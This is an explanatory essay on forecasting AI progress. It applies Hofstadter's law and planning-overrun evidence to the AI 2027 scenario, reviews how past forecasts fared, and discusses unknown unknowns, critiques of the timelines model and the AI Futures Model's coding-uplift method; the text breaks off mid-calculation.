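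InfoQ adds that underestimates are most common where firms compete on price, and that in-house projects show no such tendency. Selection may explain a large part of the software figures, though it can't explain the computer exercise, because every student had to do the same exercise regardless of what they predicted. If it does explain much of the software figures, a correction based on projects that won a bidding round would be too large for an estimate that wasn't used to choose between projects.

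People also give estimates they don't believe. As Buehler and colleagues note, supporters of a large construction project may quote a low cost and an early date to win political approval. We can then infer little about their judgement from the overrun.

Padding estimates can lower productivity. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a company that began paying project leaders a bonus for accurate predictions. Accuracy improved greatly the next year, but productivity fell. The leaders had raised their estimates to figures they were almost sure to meet, then spent the spare time on extra testing, training and documentation. The company soon dropped the bonus.

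The median ratio of 1.0 in the data from Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore does not prove good judgement. The project budgets came out of negotiations within each organisation and often included a reserve of up to 15%. Teams can also meet a tight schedule by doing worse work. In one experiment by Jørgensen and a colleague, programmers made more errors when the estimate was 40% below what their earlier work suggested they needed. Past schedules may look more accurate than they would if every project had to meet a fixed standard.

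## Applying Hofstadter's law to AI forecasts

Larger software projects typically overrun by 20% or more. Delays affect a forecast's human-only times and its multipliers differently, so this overrun doesn't justify adding 20% to every AI date.

### Which number the law corrects

In simplified form,

calendar time = kH/m

where H is the human-only time the forecaster expects, m is the progress multiplier and k is the overrun factor. If research takes 30% longer than expected, k is 1.3.

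Greenblatt argued in reply to Newman that the multiplier needs no correction of its own, because it compares the speed of research with AI to the speed without it. Suppose a forecaster expects a project to take a human team 20 months and an AI-assisted team 4 months, so m is 5. If unexpected trouble makes both teams take 1.5 times as long, they need 30 months and 6 months, and m is still 5 because the delays cancel out. The human-only estimate still needs to be corrected from 20 months to 30, which raises the calendar time with AI from 4 months to 6. Greenblatt agreed that Hofstadter's law applies to the human-only times, but pointed out that those in the AI 2027 forecast were already quite long.

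Newman doubted that the cancellation would be so neat in practice, because work with AI can have delays of its own. A company might have an AI that outperforms people at every part of research and still need time to adopt it throughout the organisation. He conceded that this delay might not matter inside a leading AI company, and offered it only to show that forecasters could be missing something.

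To add his point to the formula, suppose human-only work takes k times as long as planned and AI-assisted work takes a times as long as planned. The true human-only time is kH and the true multiplier is m × k/a, so the calendar time is aH/m, which doesn't depend on k. If the AI-assisted team in the example takes twice as long as planned, it needs 8 months, however late the human team would have been. Past overruns by human teams then help only in estimating a. This assumes that the forecaster got m by comparing two planned durations. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated their multipliers separately from their human-only times, so the errors in the two estimates needn't cancel.

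Fixed-length delays matter most late in a takeoff. In the AI 2027 forecast, the last 95 years of human work take about eight weeks. A 30% overrun would add 28 years of human work but only two and a half weeks of calendar time. A company that spent two weeks testing and installing each new AI would lose almost as much time.

One of the AI 2027 forecasters accepted that they probably have a bias to correct, to the extent that their method resembles planning. Their method most resembles planning in the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, where Kokotajlo and Lifland had to imagine which skills the AI would lack. They extrapolated the later steps from past research, which already includes delays, but they had to guess many of the inputs.

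### Forecasts that were too slow

Lifland gave Hofstadter's law little weight because following it would have made his own forecasts worse. In about 2022, his median date for human-level general AI was around 2060. By spring 2025, it was about 2031. He had underestimated both AI's test scores and its effects in the real world. But part of the change came from the model he helped build for AI 2027, and a forecaster's change of mind doesn't show that the new date is right.

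Forecasts with known outcomes are better evidence. In 2022, a tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

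| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Hofstadter's law fits those industrial projects much better than it fits AI test scores. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

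A later panel was also too cautious about mathematics. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked 339 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Reynolds, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, reports that experts and superforecasters both gave about 20% for 2030. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

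The low figures may partly reflect the question's rules. The institute waits at least two years before recognising a solution, so it can't confirm either result before late 2028. The superforecaster Reynolds interviewed gave only a 2% chance for 2027 for this reason. That forecast will probably prove right, even though AI had solved the mathematics by then. He gave 40% for 2030, partly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from a solution. OpenAI published first, about twenty months after that statement.

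People who follow AI closely have made smaller errors in forecasting its test results. Epoch AI examined a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The last column of the table is a new calculation, in which 100% means the median forecast was exactly right.

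| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual change as a share of the forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
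| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 14% |

Some of the error in the revenue forecast came from an outdated starting figure. With the correct figure of $6.4 billion, someone who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, which was still far too low.

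*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Most of those who overestimated it were leaders of AI companies, and their errors were small. What they expected within six months took six to 18 months, which means a k of 1 to 3. That pattern makes sense if Hofstadter's law is about people planning their own work, because company leaders are the only group in the comparison who do that.

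### How far reality has fallen behind AI 2027

The AI 2027 forecasters grade their scenario by comparing the speed of real events with the speed of events in the scenario. A pace of 50% means developments take twice as long as in the scenario, so k is 1 divided by the pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the overall pace at about 65% in February and raised it to about 75% in a note added in July. The August grading gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the choice of measures and how to combine them. That range implies a k between 1.1 and 1.4, close to the usual overrun for large software projects.

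The results behind the overall figure vary widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 104% of the pace in a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. It grew at only 66% of the pace of the curve the forecasters originally published, but that curve contained an error.

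Some of the improvement since February may also come from the choice of measures. For the August grading, the forecasters dropped their mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified that had proved too high.

Progress could be slower than in the AI 2027 scenario and still be about as fast as its lead author, Kokotajlo, expected. This is because the scenario described the forecasters' most likely year, not their median. The forecasters calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. When they published AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat harder milestone, was early 2028.

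In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also applied the 65% pace to the takeoff, which lengthened it from about a year to about a year and a half. That is a strong assumption, because they measured the pace before AI had automated most of the research. A k of 1.1 to 1.4 would lengthen the ten-month path to between 11 and 14 months. It would also raise the human-only time to a superhuman AI researcher from 4 years to at most 5.6, well inside the forecasters' range of 1.5 to 10 years.

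### The forecast that AI would write 90% of the code

The best-known forecast to run late came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in March 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he thought that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. He expected people to still decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure.

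Greenblatt checked the forecast in October 2025, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, interpreting it charitably as applying only to Anthropic. From public statements and conversations with staff, he estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that the company merged. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If all useful code is counted, including scripts run only once, AI's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Amodei had recently called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held for many teams but not uniformly.

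Anthropic later published its own figures for merged code.

| Date | Months after the forecast | AI's share of Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | – | Low single digits |
| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% (Greenblatt's estimate) |
| May 2026 | 14 | More than 80% |
| September 2026 | 18 | More than 90% |

If the last two figures are comparable, the share probably passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the forecast, or 2.3 to 3 times Amodei's upper limit of six months. Greenblatt had expected it to take 9 to 15 months. The May figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and the remainder includes code that other software generated. On the broadest count, the forecast may have been only about a month late. If it were applied to all the world's programmers, it would be later than any of these figures suggest. But it was far closer than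 a forecast of no change would have been, since AI wrote almost none of Anthropic's merged code at the start of 2025.

The second part of the forecast came true for some individuals, but not for Anthropic as a whole by the twelve-month mark. In January 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, hadn't written any code himself for more than two months.

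Amodei has since narrowed the forecast. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Patel that it had come true "at least at some places" and that the share of lines of code was "a very weak criterion". Much harder criteria include AI doing 90% of an engineer's whole job, from setting up computers to writing memos, and companies needing 90% fewer engineers.

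The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of speedup because the total can grow. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as before, and the company credited more than 80% of recent code to Claude. If Claude wrote exactly 80%, the rest would still be 1.6 times as much as engineers used to merge. AI could in principle have reached that share without replacing any code that people would otherwise have written, though Cherny's case shows that it has replaced a good deal. But Greenblatt guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

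### Why the errors differ by type

Test scores are the easiest of these quantities to forecast, because they have clear definitions and a long record. Forecasts of AI's real-world effects have been too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had worse data on these effects than on test scores. It also cites Patel's observation that AI becomes more impressive as fast as optimists predict but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The survey mostly fits that description, although AI revenue grew faster than either group expected.

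Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents, and his estimate of the largest training run in 2024 held up, but most of his political and cultural predictions did not. A company's decision to trust AI with its research depends partly on its managers and partly on regulators, so forecasters who predict test scores well may not predict the speed of a takeoff as well.

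A more basic problem with forecasts of research speedup is that nobody knew the starting value. The AI Futures Project says that it published AI 2027 before METR's trial found that AI had slowed developers down, and that its estimate for early 2025 was too high. At the end of 2025, it estimated that AI was helping research about as much as it had originally estimated for the start of that year. The following November, Lifland and colleagues assessed Anthropic and put the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large swing in less than a year is probably due as much to poor measurement as to changes in AI.

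The leading companies no longer do AI research without AI, so they will never observe how long the same work would have taken people alone. If a step forecast to take four months with AI takes six, observers won't know whether the work was harder than expected or AI helped less.

### Whether fast progress shows how much remains

Newman accepted that a history of underestimating AI is a good reason to ignore Hofstadter's law, or even to apply it in reverse. But he suggested another interpretation of that history, in which people noticed details of intelligence they had missed before as AI improved. Measured by those details, progress from GPT-1, a 2018 language model, to o3, a 2025 reasoning model, looks enormous and very fast. The remaining distance to human-level AI may contain just as many details, so AI could improve faster than anyone expected and still be further from human level than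 anyone thought.

Newman called this an intuition and offered no evidence beyond the gap between AI's test scores and its usefulness at work. It is testable, because it implies that expected arrival dates should keep moving back as AI improves, as they did for computer chess.

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later, then earlier. In April 2025, his median for a superhuman coder was a little under three years away. By the end of the year, his median for an Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone, was late 2029, about four years away. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that date up to mid-2028, a little over two years away, and Lifland's date moved by a similar amount. If forecasters always found more work left than they expected, the second change would also have been a delay.

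## Unknown unknowns and which way they push a forecast

Unknown unknowns are factors a forecaster hasn't thought of and so has given no parameter or probability. Correcting a forecast by how late past projects finished accounts for some of them, because those delays include time spent on steps the planners forgot. But this method needs similar finished projects, and nobody has fully automated AI research before.

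American weapons engineers talked about unknown unknowns long before the phrase became famous. In 1968, Lieutenant General William Bunker wrote that complex weapons programmes faced both "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", which contractors called "unk-unks". The Pentagon's official history, written by the OSD Historical Office, devotes a chapter on 1960s procurement to "unanticipated unknowns".

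Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous in February 2002, when a journalist asked him about reports that Iraq had no direct link to terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. In *Known and Unknown* (2011), he recalls first hearing a version of it in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both served on a commission on missile threats. Its members worried that intelligence analysts treated a lack of information about an activity as a sign that nothing was happening. Similarly, leaving a factor out of a forecasting model amounts to assuming that it has no effect.

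### Uncertain values, missing probabilities and missing factors

Forecasters can be ignorant in different ways, which call for different remedies:

- They may know that a quantity matters but not know its value. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would probably take humans 1.5 to 10 years, and their simulation tries many values from that range.
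- They may know a question but have no agreed probability for the answer. Governments might stop companies from automating AI research, but there are no past cases from which to calculate how often that happens. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), called this "uncertainty" and kept the word "risk" for chances that people can measure.
- They may leave a factor out of the model altogether, as the AI Futures Project did with retraining time until August 2026.

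Running a simulation thousands of times shows the effect of uncertain values, but not the effect of factors the simulation leaves out.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, sort errors in scientific risk estimates into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, but his theory left out heating from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. A calculation error destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999, because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

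### A formula for a model that may be wrong

Ord and colleagues point out that a model gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the model is sound. The overall probability of an event X is

P(X) = P(X given the model is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is not) × P(not sound)

"Sound" here means good enough for the purpose, since every model leaves something out.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that AI will go from superhuman coder to superintelligence within a year. The forecaster is 70% sure the model is sound, and has a fallback estimate of 30% in case it isn't. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 51%. If the fallback estimate were 80% instead, the result would be 66%. Doubt about the model moves the forecast towards the fallback estimate, which may be higher or lower than the model's.

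| Model's probability | Overall, with a fallback of 30% | Overall, with a fallback of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 25% |
| 60% | 51% | 66% |
| 98% | 78% | 93% |

Doubt about a model shifts a forecast in a predictable direction only when the model's answer is extreme. Ord and colleagues were writing about disasters with estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, where almost any alternative estimate would be higher. They note that the reverse holds for events estimated to be nearly certain. By the same reasoning, doubt about the model should usually lower a progress multiplier of 2,000, because few plausible alternatives would be higher. It has no obvious effect on a median arrival date in the middle of the range experts consider plausible.

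The chance that a model is unsound can be large. Newman described the AI 2027 forecast as a series of intuitive guesses, most of which depend on one another, so he thought the result deserved much less confidence than any single guess. If a forecast relies on ten independent guesses, each with a 5% chance of being badly wrong, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is.

A second model helps if its errors are independent of the first model's. If each has a 30% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 9%. But AI 2027's two methods for forecasting when the superhuman coder would arrive both extended the same trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, so a mistake about that trend would affect both.

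### Forgotten steps

The usual view is that unknown unknowns slow things down. This follows if a project is a series of steps that must all happen one after another, because a forgotten step can only add time.

In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Newman argued that a 2,000-fold speedup leaves no room for even very minor issues, unless AI can fix them or find a way around them. At that speed, work that would take humans a year takes about four and a half hours. If each year's worth of work also involved one unforeseen day of waiting, the multiplier would fall from 2,000 to about 310. The same delay would reduce a multiplier of 5 only to about 4.93.

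### Forgotten shortcuts

A list of steps usually describes only one way of reaching a goal, and any step it omits can only lengthen that route. Suppose the known route takes 12 months. A forgotten two-month step lengthens it to 14, but if researchers discover a nine-month route, they will use that instead. An unknown 15-month route matters only if the known one ends up taking longer than that, in which case it limits the delay. Overlooked routes can therefore only shorten the time to the goal.

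A commenter under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* illustrated this with flight. Evolution took millions of years to produce birds, but people built much heavier aircraft using only methods that work within years. An AI that thinks very fast might avoid any research method that needs months of experiments, perhaps by testing ideas on very small models. Newman called the point valid but doubted that an AI with uneven abilities would plan well enough to get around its own weaknesses. He also thought small models might show how to improve only some abilities. The commenter agreed that progress could well be slow.

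Shortcuts are therefore most likely where researchers can reach the same result in many ways, as when they look for a more efficient algorithm. They are least likely for a step that every route must include, such as a final training run.

### Obstacles already in the trend

Many forecasts extend a past trend instead of listing steps. AI has improved despite failed training runs, bad data, software bugs and chip shortages, most of which were unknown unknowns to somebody beforehand. If such problems keep appearing at the same rate, the trend already reflects their effect, and a forecaster who adds more time for them counts them twice.

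The trend doesn't account for new kinds of obstacle, old obstacles that become more severe, or new sources of speed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projects that the main trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will continue until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a slowdown include tighter regulation, a change in investor sentiment, and shortages of chips or energy. It also lists the automation of a substantial part of AI research as a possible cause of acceleration.

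This argument works better for the next year or two than for a takeoff. Nobody has observed research with a progress multiplier of 25, so no past trend reflects the obstacles that would appear at that speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland had to build that part of their forecast by listing steps and estimating gains, so any step they forgot would make the takeoff take longer than they forecast.

### Automated hardware research

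Some known omissions make takeoff forecasts too slow. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 leaves out the possibility that AI will design better chips, speed up their production and automate other parts of the economy. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, expects these changes to take longer than software improvements but thinks a year could be enough for them to matter. The model also omits the possibility that companies with vast amounts of AI labour will switch to research that needs less compute.

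Lifland could name these omissions, so they are not unknown unknowns, but they show that a missing factor isn't always an obstacle. He thinks that unknown mistakes in the model probably make takeoff look too fast, but that the omissions he can name have a larger effect in the opposite direction.

Missing obstacles and missing accelerators also affect different outcomes. A three-month delay lengthens a six-month takeoff by half but barely changes a ten-year one, while better chips can shorten a ten-year takeoff much more than a six-month one. Suppose a model produces three equally likely takeoffs of 0.5, 2 and 10 years. Adding a three-month delay to the first two and letting better hardware shorten the third to 6 years gives 0.75, 2.25 and 6 years. The median rises from 2 years to 2.25, but the mean falls from 4.2 years to 3. There may therefore be no single answer to whether unknown factors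 make takeoff faster or slower.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 timelines model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of AI 2027's timelines model, which estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. One of the model's methods extrapolates METR's measurements of AI's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

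With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. titotal pointed out that even an AI that starts out limited to nanosecond-long tasks would reach any target by then. titotal also drew two curves that fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other reached only a few months.

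In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that many curves fit the data but defended their own. They argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length should have an infinite time horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. They now thought they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight. The two sides disagreed about the shape of the curve, so it was a known unknown.

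The forecasters had missed a mistake in their code. When titotal ran the model backwards to 2022, it gave a research speed of about 0.6, as if the AI tools of the time had made researchers slower. Lifland and Kokotajlo traced this mostly to a bug in how the model calculated AI's contribution to research. Fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months.

They also corrected problems that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made a few smaller changes. With Lifland's parameters, the median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters had expected errors and offered to pay people who found them (titotal and Johnson received $500 each), but they hadn't expected errors of this size. In their first reply to titotal, they said the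 criticisms wouldn't significantly move their overall median, and they later added a note that the resulting changes might.

Other corrections have gone the opposite way. According to the same response, Davidson's earlier model of AI takeoff had badly wrong values for some key parameters, and correcting them moved its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030, even though the correction added no missing factor.

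### Whether an allowance for the unknown can be tested

An adjustment for unknown unknowns can look like a fudge, because a forecaster who dislikes a model's result can add or subtract several years without explaining why. titotal declined to discuss AI 2027's all-things-considered forecast, the final judgement after such adjustments, because the forecasters had published no details of how they reached it.

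Forecasters can't check whether a particular unknown factor exists, but they can check whether their allowance for unknown factors is about the right size by looking at how wrong similar models have been. Counting from April 2025, the time-horizon method's original median was 28 months away and its corrected median was 55 months away, about twice as long. Counting from 2023, the year of Davidson's model, the correction to that model reduced the wait from about 17 years to about 7, or 0.4 times as long. If these two corrections were typical, a forecaster should make the range much wider but hardly move its middle, because the geometric mean of 2 and 0.4 is about 0.9.

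Two cases are too few to show which way unknown unknowns push a forecast, and both concern timelines rather than takeoff. They also compare old models with corrected ones rather than with actual events. Before titotal's critique, Lifland had added a year or two to his own date to allow for unknown errors, and by December 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate. That supports his judgement about his own model, but the dates can't be properly tested until a superhuman coder arrives.

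Forecasters can run a similar test on takeoff models by recording each factor they add and how far it moves the result. If the added factors kept making the predicted takeoff slower, that would be evidence for a lasting adjustment toward slower takeoff. The record would still be biased if critics looked harder for mistakes in forecasts they found alarming.

A commenter on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* suggested hedging by choosing plans that hold up under the worst of several plausible probability distributions, and thought a model was still useful for narrowing that set. Lifland also favours plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, but points out that the phrase gives little guidance without numbers. If human-level general AI were equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of it arriving within ten years would be only 1%. Someone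 who gives even a little weight to the dates researchers at AI companies expect would put the chance much higher and make different plans.

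## How forecasters adjust their numbers

A forecaster who knows about an obstacle can build it into a model or adjust the model's output afterwards. The AI Futures Project has done both since AI 2027 came out. Its published numbers show how large its corrections are, and several of the corrections make the predicted progress faster.

### What the AI Futures Model contains

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both the timelines model and the takeoff model behind AI 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced it, describes software progress as depending on three things. Coding labour, which combines human programmers and AI agents, determines how quickly a company can set up experiments. Experiment compute limits how many it can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one.

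The model therefore includes both the compute objection and the main reply to it. As AI takes over the coding, extra coding helps less and less, while better taste keeps helping.

For the period before an Automated Coder, the original model extended METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. It allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for later doublings of task length being easier than earlier ones.

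After that, the speed of the takeoff depends mostly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if only taste improved, though in 38% of simulations better taste alone would make each doubling faster than the last. At the median rate, eight doublings, a 256-fold increase, would take 16.5 times as long as the first alone, compared with 3.1 times in the older model. The two models' takeoffs differ by less than this because the new one also includes growth in compute.

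### Why weaker early help meant a later date

With every parameter at Lifland's median, the AI 2027 time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicted one in December 2031. The post divides the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Experiment compute becomes an input, alongside labour | 1 year |
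| The leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mainly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the five came from AI falling behind the expected time-horizon trend. Most of the rest came from changes in how the forecasters modeled research, including their treatment of two of the bottlenecks that critics had raised.

One cause of the two-year item is an assumption that the forecasters hadn't realised they were making in the older model. They assumed that if AI permanently doubled research output, software would permanently improve twice as fast. But faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain fades unless research effort keeps rising.

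The forecasters had also overestimated the speedup from partly automated research. In their older model, an AI halfway to a superhuman coder provided half of the final speedup, with both speedups measured on a logarithmic scale. If the superhuman coder's multiplier is 5, the halfway AI's is √5, or about 2.2. About half of the overestimate came from a bug and half from this method of interpolation.

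A simplified example shows how much the halfway value matters. Suppose humans alone would need five years to build a superhuman coder. If the multiplier rises smoothly from 1 to 5, the calendar-time formula gives 2.5 years. If the multiplier has reached only 1.3 at the halfway point and then rises to 5, the formula gives 3.3 years. The second case takes longer, even though the final multiplier is the same, because the first half of the work gets little speedup.

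### Extending the trend in coding uplift

A serious weakness of the time-horizon method is that nobody knows how long a task an Automated Coder should be able to complete. The forecast also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing the faster-than-exponential curve with an exponential one delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. In December 2025 he said he would rather extend a trend in coding uplift if the data existed.

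Eight months later the forecasters tried it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made coding uplift their preferred way of estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive. Coding uplift here is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

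months to Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1)]

U₀ is coding uplift now, U₁ is coding uplift when an Automated Coder arrives, and D is the number of months uplift minus one takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and 5 months for D. With these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

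| Coding uplift now | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Coding uplift at Automated Coder | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |

The lowest starting value, 1.04, is the bottom of METR's estimate from its follow-up trial with developers, and Kokotajlo treated it as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 means AI currently provides a fifth as much extra output, but it adds only a year to the wait because each halving of the initial uplift minus one adds one doubling time. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion.

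The evidence on the doubling time is poor. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the later figure, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

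If staff always overstate the extra output by the same factor, the exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time. But the two surveys covered different groups, which could explain some of the apparent growth. The 1.25 was the median among 30 especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a larger poll.

The full AI Futures Model also accounts for changes in compute, staff and AI's help with research. It calculates coding uplift at the arrival of an Automated Coder rather than taking it as an input, and with median settings the result is 32. Kokotajlo used a lower figure, 20, in the simple version because AI may do some coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

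The forecasters also tried extrapolating AI revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They had to guess how much revenue a company would have when it built an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave nearly the same date "independently", and became slightly more confident as a result.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgement and admitted they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift method before he set his uplift parameters. All three methods also feed into the same model, so an error in that model's assumptions about future compute would affect all three.

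### Adjusting the date for what the model leaves out

After running the model, each forecaster adjusts the result to get an all-things-considered forecast. Lifland's adjustments for unknown errors have mostly made his dates later. In 2025, his model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and his adjusted median was 2030.

When the new model appeared that December, he moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, for two reasons. He allowed for unknown errors, though less than before because the forecasters had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also allowed for a shortage of training data, whereas the model assumes that data will improve in step with algorithms. Together the two adjustments lengthened the wait from about five years to about six and a half, or roughly 30%. In August 2026 he again moved his forecast later for the same two reasons,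 and his allowance for unknown errors was again smaller than in AI 2027.

Kokotajlo was less sure which way to adjust. His intuition was that an Automated Coder was less than five years away, and he had private information that also suggested earlier dates, but caution was a reason to choose later ones. In December 2025 he moved all his dates a year later, which changed his Automated Coder date from 2029 to 2030 in round numbers (the AI Futures Project later gave the adjusted date as late 2029). He also widened the range in both directions. By August 2026, he moved the model's date only one month earlier, because events running at 75% of AI 2027's pace implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

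Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, published his first adjustments that month. With his settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%.

He had reasons for both an earlier and a later date. He now expected AI companies to invest more than the model assumed, and a preliminary test by a new organisation, P-Zero Research, suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But he worried that AI's judgement and reliability might improve more slowly than its technical skill and hold back coding. He also allowed for unknown unknowns, which he expected to make the median later.

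The earlier formula for a model that may be wrong helps to interpret the size of these cuts. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the model is sound and a 25% chance of a slower world, where an Automated Coder has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035. Then

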